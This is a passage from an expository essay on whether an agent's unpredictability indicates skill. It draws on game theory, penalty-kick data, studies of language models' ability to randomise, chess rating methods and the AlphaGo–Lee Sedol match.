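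Most of these tasks have no opponent. *GTBench* (2024) includes one, although its models are now old. GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.2 played against versions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In games without chance, the higher-temperature versions had relative scores of −0.10, −0.12 and −0.34, where zero means that neither side did better. In games with an element of chance, the effect depended on the model. The individual figures are rough because each experiment had only 20 matches, but the less predictable player showed no sign of an advantage in the games without chance.

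### An agent that surprises you and keeps winning

Someone who thinks surprise does indicate superiority can accept all of this and reply that it only explains why weak agents are surprising. Noise doesn't win games, so an agent that surprises you and keeps winning must be winning for some other reason.

The arithmetic supports the reply. Imagine an agent that makes 40 moves per game, 20 percent of them at random, and suppose that a quarter of those random moves lose the game outright. The agent gets through a game without such a blunder 0.95⁴⁰ of the time, or about 13 percent. Its chance of doing this ten times in a row is about one in 800 million. If you see it win ten straight games against competent opponents, you can rule out noise of this kind. (Against opponents who don't punish blunders, you can't.)

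A move you hadn't considered makes you more confident that you will win if your opponent is playing randomly, but more confident that you will lose if your opponent is much stronger than you. According to *Belief in Intelligence*, such predictions about the result are the whole empirical content of "Kasparov is the better player."

The same knowledge can make an agent's choices both surprising and successful. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they lacked the physics that makes it work. A sketch of a machine that didn't work would have puzzled them just as much, and they would have had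 to build both to find out which one worked.

The reply works against noise and error, which lose the agent games, but not against indifference, labelling or an unfamiliar style, which may not affect its results. For example, two copies of a chess program could both win all their games and differ only in how they choose between equally good moves. Half of their moves come from positions with four equally good options. One copy picks among them at random, and the other always takes the first on its list. The expected surprisal for a predictor who knows both programs completely is 1 bit per move for the first copy and 0 for the second, although both win every game.

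## The view that unpredictability is a chosen strategy

Always taking the first move on its list did not weaken that chess program, because chess players take turns and each sees the other's move before replying. The same habit would be ruinous in a game where both sides choose at the same moment, since an opponent who guesses your choice can pick whatever beats it. In such games a good player may deliberately use a mixed strategy, a rule that picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. Her choices will then surprise even a predictor who knows the rule. High surprisal could therefore be a sign of skilled play, at least where guessing the opponent's choice matters, though the mathematics of these games only partly supports this.

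### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a penny at the same time, heads up or tails up. The matcher takes both pennies if they show the same side, and her opponent takes both if they don't. If she always plays heads, she loses every round once her opponent notices.

Suppose she plays heads with probability p instead. Her average gain per round is then

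2p − 1 pennies if her opponent plays heads

1 − 2p pennies if her opponent plays tails

These two numbers add up to zero, so if one is positive the other is negative, and an opponent who knows p can choose the side on which she loses. Both are zero only when p = 1/2. If she flips her coin, she breaks even on average against anybody, and no other strategy guarantees her that much. The same reasoning applies to her opponent. When both flip their coins, neither can gain by changing alone, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

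The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a whole class of games has such a solution. His minimax theorem covers any game with two players and finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). If E(x, y) is the first player's average payoff when she plays the mix x and her opponent plays the mix y, then

max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)]

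The left side is the most she can guarantee herself if her opponent knows her probabilities and replies as well as possible. The right side is the least he can hold her to if she knows his probabilities and does the same. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is zero in matching pennies.

Surprisal is a crude measure of how well someone mixes. A matcher who plays heads 60 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.97 bits per round, close to the maximum of 1, yet an opponent who has noticed takes an average of a fifth of a penny from her per round. Alternating heads and tails is far worse, because anyone who spots the pattern wins every round, even though the proportions are exactly right. A proper mix requires both the right proportions and choices that don't depend on earlier ones.

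### Why mixing does not make a player superior

In equilibrium, all the actions in a player's mix have the same expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. If one had a higher expected payoff than another, the player could gain by choosing it more often, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium. Because of this indifference property, a player gains nothing in expectation by choosing an improbable action from the mix over a probable one.

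In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the game's value is zero. The game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same options and payoffs, so if one could guarantee herself more than zero, the other could too, which is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss.

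In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy chooses each move at random with equal probability. She is as unpredictable as a player of this game can be, yet on average she only breaks even with any opponent, whether the strongest in the world or a child who plays rock every time.

In some games, an equilibrium mixer does beat weak opponents. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the equilibrium would never use it, but an opponent who played it in a tenth of the rounds would give the mixer an average gain of 0.1 per round. Poker players can make many mistakes of this sort. The mixer's entropy is 1.58 bits whether or not her opponent makes the mistake, so her profit comes from his errors and not from how hard she is to predict.

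### When the predictable player wins

Suppose instead that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half of the rounds against him and loses a quarter, so a player who always plays paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average, while the uniform mixer still earns 0. The paper player earns the most but has the lowest entropy, at 0 bits. The opponent who loses to her has 1.5 bits, and the uniform mixer has the most, at about 1.58.

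The philosopher Thomas Icard gives the general argument in *Why Be Random?* (2019). The expected payoff of a mix is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So once a player has a forecast of what her opponent will do, some single action is at least as good as any mix. If the forecast differs from the equilibrium proportions, mixing is usually worse. Icard allows two exceptions. A player may be unsure what to do and find that the best option she knows of happens to be random, and an agent with limited memory can provably do better with a randomising device than without one.

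The argument depends on an accurate forecast. If the rock player notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses a full point per round, and each such loss cancels the gain from four earlier rounds. Icard describes a goalkeeper who expects a kicker to shoot right because he did so the last three times. The keeper then suspects that the kicker has foreseen this and will go left, and then worries that the kicker has foreseen that too. Icard grants that randomising looks like a good way to stay safe if your opponent may be shrewder than you.

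### Penalty kicks

Even a player who needs to mix can be too random. A football penalty is close to matching pennies, because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds and the goalkeeper has to commit as the kicker strikes it. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England, and gives these scoring rates, in percent.

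| | Keeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Keeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to his weaker side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kicker shoots to his natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

The kicker's equilibrium mix is the one that leaves the keeper indifferent between his two dives. If k is the probability of a shot to the weaker side, then

58.30k + 92.91(1 − k) = 94.97k + 69.92(1 − k)

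which gives k = 22.99/59.66, or about 0.385. A kicker who sends 39 percent of his shots to the weaker side and 61 percent to the natural side scores 79.6 percent of the time, whichever way the keeper dives. His entropy is 0.96 bits.

A kicker who decides by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A keeper who knows this can dive to the kicker's weaker side every time, which cuts the scoring rate by four percentage points, to (58.30 + 92.91)/2, or 75.6 percent. The keeper benefits from the kicker's excess randomness despite being the more predictable player.

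| Share of shots to the weaker side | Entropy, in bits | Scoring rate against a keeper who knows the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 69.9% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 76.2% |
| 38.5% | 0.96 | 79.6% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 75.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 58.3% |

The kicker in the second row is easier to predict than the coin tosser and still scores more often. The coin tosser's trouble is that his two options are not equally good, and he takes the harder shot too often. (The scoring rates are averages over many players, so the best mix for a particular kicker will differ somewhat.)

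### How well people mix

The professionals in Palacios-Huerta's sample came close to equilibrium. Kickers shot to their weaker side 39.98 percent of the time, against a predicted 38.54, and keepers dived to that side 42.31 percent of the time, against a predicted 41.99. A keeper who exploited the kickers' small error would have lowered their scoring rate from 79.6 percent to 79.1.

Averages can look right even when individuals err in opposite directions, so Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been in at least 30 penalties. By the indifference property, a player in equilibrium should succeed equally often on both sides. The tests rejected this for 3 of the 42 players at the 5 percent significance level, where chance alone would produce about 2 rejections. One of the three, Penev of Atlético Madrid, scored with all 16 of his shots to his weaker side and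 18 of 24 to his natural side. On those figures he should have used his weaker side more, though such a record will sometimes occur by chance.

Palacios-Huerta tested the second requirement, independence, by counting runs, which are unbroken series of choices of the same side. A player who switches sides too often produces too many runs. Of the 42 players, 2 failed this test, again about as many as chance would produce. Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021) reprints the abstract of a later paper in which Palacios-Huerta obtained both results for Diego Maradona's career penalties.

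With 30 to 50 penalties per player, these tests can detect only large departures from randomness in any one person. The pooled tests are stronger, but in Palacios-Huerta's simulations they still failed about 30 percent of the time to detect goalkeepers who dived to each side equally often. Penalties also make it easier to be random, since players rarely take more than 15 to 20 in a season and the opponents change. But he reports that choices were also independent in penalty shootouts, where the kicks follow one another within minutes.

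According to Palacios-Huerta, Walker and Wooders (2001) found that professional tennis players won about equally often on first serves in either direction, as equilibrium requires, but switched direction too often for their choices to be random.

People in laboratories make the same mistake and tend to avoid repeating themselves when asked for random sequences. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews research reporting that people also favour rock on the first move of rock-paper-scissors, and that some follow rules such as repeating a winning move and changing a losing one. An opponent who knows these tendencies can exploit them. Palacios-Huerta suggests that laboratory subjects do badly because they are new to the game and have little time to learn it. He cites a 1986 experiment in which some subjects learned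 to choose randomly after several hours of training, which fits the idea that mixing is a learnable skill.

### Whether language models can mix

Language models normally draw their words at random, but the models tested in *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) failed to randomize their answers as instructed. Yang and Zhang asked the models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate conversations. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2 percent of the time. Gemini and seven other models switched from almost never answering "1" to almost always doing so as the requested probability passed one half. In a version of matching pennies, the models could work out the correct mix of moves but failed to carry it out.

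Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum made essentially no difference, probably because a model that reasons in writing generates an argument for one answer before giving it. A higher temperature varies the wording of the argument, but once the argument is complete, only one answer fits it.

Training seems to be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which has only learned to continue text, with four versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Each played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see its move probabilities and countered the likeliest move. A player who chose all three moves with equal probability would average a net score (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage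 lost) of zero. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base version scored −15.0 and the four further-trained versions scored between −21.3 and −50.1. The further-trained versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

Among the models that West and Potts tested, those that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on tasks that required unpredictability. A predictor who knew these models well would therefore have found the more capable ones, as measured by the benchmarks, less surprising on those tasks. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, likewise found that instruction-trained models were worse at sampling than their own base versions in every family they could compare, and that the gap widened with each stage of training. The same models could describe the distribution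 accurately when asked for it in a single reply.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) separates knowing the equilibrium mix from carrying it out. He tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a lopsided form of matching pennies. The matcher earns k times a base prize for matching on an action called Top, twice the base prize for matching on the other action, and the base prize for failing to match. The opponent's prizes don't depend on k. The matcher's equilibrium mix has to leave the opponent indifferent between the two actions, so it stays at one half Top however large k becomes.

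Hardly anyone plays the equilibrium mix. When k was 8, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies after reasoning, close to the 96 percent of human subjects who did so in Goeree and Holt's (2001) experiment. An opponent who predicts this avoids the match, leaving the matcher with the smallest prize. Foster read a sample of replies in which models computed the equilibrium mix correctly and then justified a single action. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

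That reply has some merit. Foster's prompt described a one-time decision, and against an opponent in equilibrium every action in the mix is equally good, so picking any one of them is not a mistake in a single round. It becomes a weakness when thousands of copies of a model make the same choice and opponents can learn it. That defense doesn't apply to Foster's second task, which had no opponent and told the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies after reasoning.

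When the models could see their earlier choices, they produced patterns much like those of human subjects. When Foster asked for even odds, five of the six models came within five percentage points of one half, but only by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48.

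Models match stated probabilities more closely when the randomness comes from a separate step. When Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, their average error on the stated probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, roughly what chance would produce in samples of this size. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) used no tool. It had the model write out a random string of characters, before it had formed an argument for any one answer, and then compute its choice from the string. To choose evenly among three options, for example, the model can add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 3 and use the remainder to pick an option. On unequal two-way choices, this method reduced the distance from the requested probabilities by 85 to 98 percent in five models.

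In the game, models with access to randomness did not always mix well, because they chose when to use the tool. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions when the two matching prizes were equal, but in only 7 percent when Top paid more. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's habits from half of its replies and playing against the other half. For four of the models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium. For Haiku and Luna, which used the tool most of the time, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

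Strong models do better against weak opponents when they stop randomizing their choices. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested models on a game whose equilibrium strategy is to choose as randomly as possible. It found that weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Prompting could make stronger models play more randomly, but they stopped randomizing to exploit weaker opponents.

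Wang and colleagues had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable habits, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing uniformly at random would average 0.67 points per round against any of the programs. Some programs followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, and a player who worked out the rule could average at least 2.6. The frontier models won more often than people did. The researchers then ran an automated search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro used a more elaborate model of the opponent than the best one for humans, so the advantage apparently came from predicting the opponent rather than from being hard to predict.

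### Mixing as a skill

The view is right that predictability hurts a player wherever an opponent can profit from guessing. A penalty kicker who always shoots to his natural side scores 69.9 percent of the time against a keeper who knows it, almost ten points less than he could guarantee by mixing sides. To avoid that loss, he has to find the right proportions and follow them without falling into a pattern, and most laboratory subjects and language models fail at one or both. A player who can do both is better at the game than one who can't, and his choices will usually have higher entropy than those of a player who always takes the same action.

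The player with the most to gain from randomness is often the weaker one. In a comment under his post *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008), Yudkowsky describes randomising against an opponent as less a way of being clever than a way of making the opponent's cleverness useless. Suppose someone reads you so well at rock-paper-scissors that she wins half of the rounds and you win a quarter, so you lose a net 0.25 points per round on average. If you start rolling a die to choose your moves, your average loss falls to zero, and your surprisal becomes 1.58 bits per move for anyone who knows about the die. The die doesn't give you her ability to outguess opponents who choose their moves without one.

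## Two views on outcomes: score results alone, or surprise together with results

When you start rolling the die, your losses stop, and anyone can see this from the running score without measuring your surprisal. If capability means achieving a goal, an obvious proposal is to score results alone. A rival proposal considers surprise together with results, on the grounds that an improbable move that works gives you information that a win alone doesn't.

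### Kasparov, Mr. G and the final position

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the same move forecasts for Kasparov and Mr. G, so his belief that Kasparov is better has to be about how the game will end. He sorts the possible endings into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G, counting resignation as a legal move that leads to a lost position. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on wins for Kasparov. Each group contains a vast number of positions, but the belief can still prove wrong, since Kasparov might lose.

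Suppose you give Kasparov a 60 percent chance of winning, a 30 percent chance of a draw and a 10 percent chance of losing. Counting a draw as half a win, his expected score is 75 percent. A friend who thinks Kasparov and his opponent are equally good might put those chances at 35, 30 and 35 percent, for an expected score of 50 percent. You and your friend can agree on the probability of every move and still disagree about the result, so you would need the result to tell which of you was closer.

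Yudkowsky can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. He makes the same point about the friend who drives him to the airport. To predict that they will arrive, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the streets, but not where in the city they start.

One reader of the essay objects that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and asks, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another replies that you can work out where the ball will end up from the odds of each bounce alone, whereas to predict Kasparov's result you also have to know that he is trying to win. A further comment, about entropy, suggests a better answer. If nearly all possible outcomes belong to the group you predicted, you learn nothing about the agent from being right. A result is therefore evidence of capability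 only when compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if someone else had made the choices. For example, a pinball can fall into the hole without anyone's help, but if it stays out for ten minutes, a good player is probably at the flippers.

### What an Elo rating can detect

In chess the baseline is an opponent of known strength. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, give the standard formula for the expected score of a player rated R against an opponent rated R′:

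expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

After the game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If K = 20, a player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1800 has an expected score of 0.24, so she gains 15.2 points if she wins and drops 4.8 if she loses. How she played doesn't affect the change. Your 75 percent for Kasparov corresponds to a rating advantage of about 191 points.

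The main drawback of scoring results alone is that a single game involves a lot of luck. If no games end in draws, the standard deviation of one game's score is about 0.5, and the standard error of the average over n games is about 0.5/√n. A 50-point Elo advantage gives an expected score of 57.1 percent, only 7.1 percentage points above even. It takes about 190 games for two standard errors to shrink to 7.1 points.

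| Elo advantage | Expected score | Games until the expected score is two standard errors above even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 47 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 11 |

Draws reduce the effect of luck. If half of the games are drawn, a player with the 50-point advantage needs about 94 games for her expected score to be two standard errors above even. But even in a match of the required length, she will fall short of that threshold about half the time, because her actual score is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it.

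### Value lost per move

A chess game has one result, but each player may make 40 decisions in it. Programs called chess engines can put a value on each decision, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. According to Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, an evaluation of +1.50 means that the player to move is figuratively a pawn and a half ahead. Centipawn loss is the engine's value for the best move minus its value for the move played. If the best move is worth +1.50 and a player chooses one worth +0.90, she loses 60 centipawns. If she plays her other 39 moves perfectly, her average loss is 1.5 centipawns per move.

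The computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth use engine values to estimate what they call an intrinsic rating, which is based on the quality of a player's moves and not on who won. Their model knows no chess beyond the engine's values, neither the pieces nor the geometry of the board. It adds a few skill parameters, which it then translates into Elo. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan gives a term that governs how likely a player is to choose an inferior move:

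u = exp(−(d/s)^c)

Here d is a scaled measure of how much worse the move is than the best one, and s and c describe the player. Regan regards s as sensitivity to small differences in value (lower is better) and c as the ability to avoid large errors (higher is better). With s = 0.1, raising c from 0.5 to 1 cuts u from 0.135 to 0.018 for a move with d = 0.4, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.61 for a trivial error with d = 0.05. A player with a high c can therefore be rather careless about tiny differences and still almost never blunder.

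Scoring players by the value they lose per move removes some of the luck, since a player who plays well and loses still gets credit for her moves. But it requires an evaluator stronger than the players, such as a chess engine. Engines usually evaluate moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, which real opponents often don't. Suppose the engine's top-rated move would win 55 percent of games against a certain opponent, while a trap he always falls for would win 70 percent. The player who sets the trap loses centipawns, although she has made the better choice against him.

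Zhou and colleagues found that adding 40 measurements of move quality per game made ratings respond only slightly faster. Their rating corrects Elo whenever a player's centipawn losses are consistently better or worse than her rating suggests. They tested it on about 10 million games played on the website Lichess in January 2019. During periods when a player was clearly improving or declining, the new rating reached each level an average of 0.28 games before ordinary Elo did. Its corrections were in the right direction 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute the modest margin to noise in individual games. They also used a smoothed version of Elo to determine whether a player's true skill was rising or falling, so their test can't show whether move quality reveals anything about skill that results don't.

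### What a win doesn't explain

Results also don't show where an advantage came from. Someone who secretly copies an engine's moves has excellent results, and so does a professional who only plays beginners, until the rating system adjusts for the opposition. One of Yudkowsky's readers distinguishes intelligence from wealth by imagining that an agent moves to a new environment, where she keeps her intelligence but may lose her wealth. Wealth hardly matters in chess because the starting positions are nearly equal, but in business or war a less intelligent agent can get better results by starting with more wealth. A comparison of strategic advantage therefore has to equalise or subtract what each side started with.

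A single rating can also hide differences between opponents. If Ann usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Cas, and Cas usually beats Ann, all by the same margin, the three will have the same rating. Their ratings will then predict even odds for every game, although each pairing has a favorite.

Results alone also cannot show that everyone has improved. When all the professionals in a game get better at the same rate, their average score against each other stays at 50 percent. To detect the improvement, you would need games against an unchanged opponent or a way to judge individual moves.

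How players win doesn't matter if you only want to predict next month's games between the same players, but it does when conditions change. If two players have the same record today, the one who wins with a prepared opening may stop winning once others have studied it, while the one who wins by calculating further ahead will probably keep winning.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The view that surprise should be read together with results draws on a thought experiment from Arbital. You are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecasts for the two players are therefore identical on every turn, and each move has the same surprisal whichever of them plays it.

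You expect to lose to Deep Blue but to have a much better chance against RandomBlue, even though you assign the same probabilities to their moves. If you could trace those forecasts through every possible continuation to the end of the game, you couldn't consistently expect different results, because the probabilities of all the moves would fix the probability of winning. Nobody can do that for chess, so your beliefs about the result contain information that your move forecasts don't.

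Now your opponent plays a move to which you gave a 2 percent probability. If you are playing Deep Blue, you should be less hopeful of winning. You had estimated a 2 percent chance that Deep Blue would calculate this move to be the best, and it did. The moves you thought more likely may be worse than you believed, but this one is probably much better than you believed, because it beat all the alternatives. If you are playing RandomBlue, you should be more hopeful. RandomBlue drew the move at random, independently of its quality, so you have no reason to revise your low opinion of the move.

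Some invented numbers show how far apart these reactions can be. Three of the four legal moves give the opponent an even chance of winning. The fourth is either a brilliancy that wins 90 percent of the time or a blunder that wins 10 percent, and you think the chance that it is a brilliancy is 2 percent. Deep Blue can tell the difference and plays the fourth move only when it is brilliant. RandomBlue plays it 2 percent of the time regardless. If Deep Blue plays it, your estimate of its winning chances rises from 51 percent to 90. If RandomBlue plays it, your estimate falls from 49 percent to

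0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

The surprisal is 5.64 bits in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what you already believed about your opponent's competence. If you don't know which opponent you are facing and consider the two equally likely, the move won't help you find out, because both play it 2 percent of the time. Your estimate of your opponent's winning chances goes from 50.0 percent to 50.8. The belief in competence that makes the move alarming has to come from other evidence, such as a record of past wins. Another of Yudkowsky's readers makes the same point about Kasparov, whose record shows that he can beat ordinary masters even if we have no idea how.

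The result of the game changes what the surprise can tell you. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| What you observe | Probability that your opponent is Deep Blue |
|---|---|
| The fourth move, result unknown | 50% |
| A win for your opponent, moves unknown | 51% |
| Another move, then a win for your opponent | 50% |
| The fourth move, then a win for your opponent | 89% |
| The fourth move, then a loss for your opponent | 10% |

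In this example, surprise alone is useless for telling the two opponents apart and a win alone is nearly useless, but together they are strong evidence. Using wins alone would take about 4,000 games. The fourth move occurs only once in 50 games, but two or three games with it would usually be enough to identify the opponent, so 150 games should suffice.

I chose these numbers to suit the argument, and a defender of scoring outcomes has a good reply. An observer with a strong engine could check whether the fourth move was brilliant. If it was a blunder, the opponent must be RandomBlue. If it was brilliant and the opponent played it, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of Deep Blue. This check requires neither the game's result nor the surprisal. So combining surprise with results is most useful to someone who can't evaluate the moves independently, as is usual for a person facing a superior player.

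It can also mislead her, because a game's result depends on many moves besides the surprising one. An article on Lichess describes a game in which the grandmaster Teimour Radjabov moved a bishop to b7 in an opening position where 430 of 462 earlier players had pushed a pawn to b4. If you forecast from those games, the pawn move had a surprisal of 0.10 bits and Radjabov's at least 3.85. He lost the game, but his problems only began later, so counting his bishop move as a surprise that failed would be unfair to it. (The article adds that the bishop move had become more popular since the database was compiled, so it would have surprised a better-informed predictor less.)

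### Originality and usefulness

Researchers who study creativity long ago rejected surprise as a sufficient criterion. In a 2012 paper, the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger described the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both original and effective. Random typing doesn't meet this definition because it isn't effective, and a copied bread recipe doesn't because it isn't original. Grace and Maher's test for additions to video games uses similar criteria.

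Dean Keith Simonton, also a psychologist, turned the definition into a formula that multiplies an idea's improbability by its usefulness and by how little its creator knew beforehand about whether it would work. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a useless idea scores zero however original it is. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) describe a creative outcome as "implausible utility". Chess problems are an example, since their solutions have to win however strange they look. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to make a computer produce counter-intuitive puzzles, using a chess engine's search to reward the results.

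Surprise isn't even a reliable sign of originality. Delacroix (2021) points out that Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything, never mentioned surprise. Alan Turing later restated her claim as the objection that computers can't take us by surprise. Delacroix calls a surprise trivial if it comes only from our limited ability to store and process data. Most people would be surprised by the 40th digit of a long division, but that doesn't make the calculator original.

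This tradition only partly supports the second view. It shows why we should test an improbable act's worth separately before admiring it, but it doesn't show that improbability adds anything to an assessment of the agent's capability. A chess player who makes one brilliant sacrifice and three blunders in every game may be more creative than her opponent, but she will still lose to him.

### Novel moves in professional Go

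Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured novelty and quality separately in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They compared moves from before and after March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol.

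The quality score comes from KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. In each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the professional's. The score is 100 percent minus the difference between the two. If the estimated win rate is 52 percent after KataGo's move and 49.5 percent after the professional's, the professional scores 97.5 percent.

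A game counted as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves never seen before in the database. Professionals had been breaking away from known sequences later and later as the stock of recorded games grew, but after 2016 they suddenly began to do so earlier. The quality of their play also rose sharply after staying fairly flat for 66 years. Win–loss records could not have revealed this, because the professionals were playing one another.

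The important comparison is between novel moves and other moves, before and after AI. The figures below are sums of coefficients from the regression, which controlled for the player and the move number. They show the difference in win rate, in percentage points, from ordinary moves before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed known sequences or came after the novel one | 0 | +0.60 |
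| The novel move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Shin and colleagues write that novelty became associated with higher quality. Novel moves did improve, but on these figures they were still slightly worse than the rest. An analyst who treated novelty as a sign of skill would have been wrong about the average novel move for most of the period and would have had little evidence for that view afterwards.

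The simplest explanation, that professionals merely memorised the programs' moves, is unlikely, though they may well have learned general ideas from the programs. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves had also improved. So had moves played just after an opponent left the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help. They also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied moves would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

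The study doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement, and it lists this as an open question. Players may have understood the game better, and so both left the old sequences and chose better moves. Novelty also differs from surprisal, because a move can be the first of its kind in a database and still be the one everybody expected. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and by move 21 about 99 percent of games had left every known sequence, so almost every game eventually contains a novel move.

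### Two moves at 1 in 10,000

Go also provides the most famous case of surprise combined with success. Lee Sedol had good reason to feel confident before he played AlphaGo in March 2016. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that until 2015 the best programs had only reached the level of strong amateurs. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that human tradition strongly discouraged at that stage. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. They reacted as you would to RandomBlue, because they didn't yet have much reason to trust the program.

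Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, says the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. According to Envisioning, this figure came from a neural network within AlphaGo, trained partly on expert games, that estimated how likely a human was to play there. The move's surprisal under that estimate is 13.3 bits. It would have been far less surprising to someone with a copy of the whole program, which could search ahead before choosing.

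The figure is also less extraordinary than it sounds. With 36 stones played, about 325 points on the board were empty. If 300 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human would choose one of the 300 in 3 percent of such positions. People remember move 37 because it was good, and hardly anyone would remember most other moves this improbable.

Two games later, Lee played a move to which Google DeepMind assigns the same probability as AlphaGo's. His move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board that admirers named "God's Touch", helped him win his only game of the match. The two moves are equal in surprisal, and they are still equal when the result of the game is counted too. Yet AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so we can infer little about which player was stronger from one improbable winning move each.

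Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, immediately after Lee's wedge. AlphaGo put its winning chances at about 70 percent at that point, and the estimate did not collapse until around move 87. It then played a series of moves that baffled the commentators and made its position worse, and it eventually resigned. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of programs that search as AlphaGo does. To save time, they discard lines of play that look irrelevant, and occasionally one of those lines decides the game.

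A forecast based on professional play would surely have given several of AlphaGo's bad moves in game four a very low probability, as it did move 37. Someone watching only the surprisal would have seen the program do the same kind of thing in both games. To spectators who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange choices, the bad moves at first looked like more strange but good ones. They had to wait for the position to deteriorate before they could tell the difference.

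## Whether surprisal rises with skill: evidence from chess

AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol are too few to show whether better players are more surprising in general. Chess provides far more data, because Lichess stores the moves of its games along with the players' ratings. Under the same predictor, strong players should have higher surprisal than weak ones if surprisal is a sign of superior capability, and lower surprisal if it comes mostly from noise and error. Both patterns occur, depending on the predictor.

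### Predicting what a person will play

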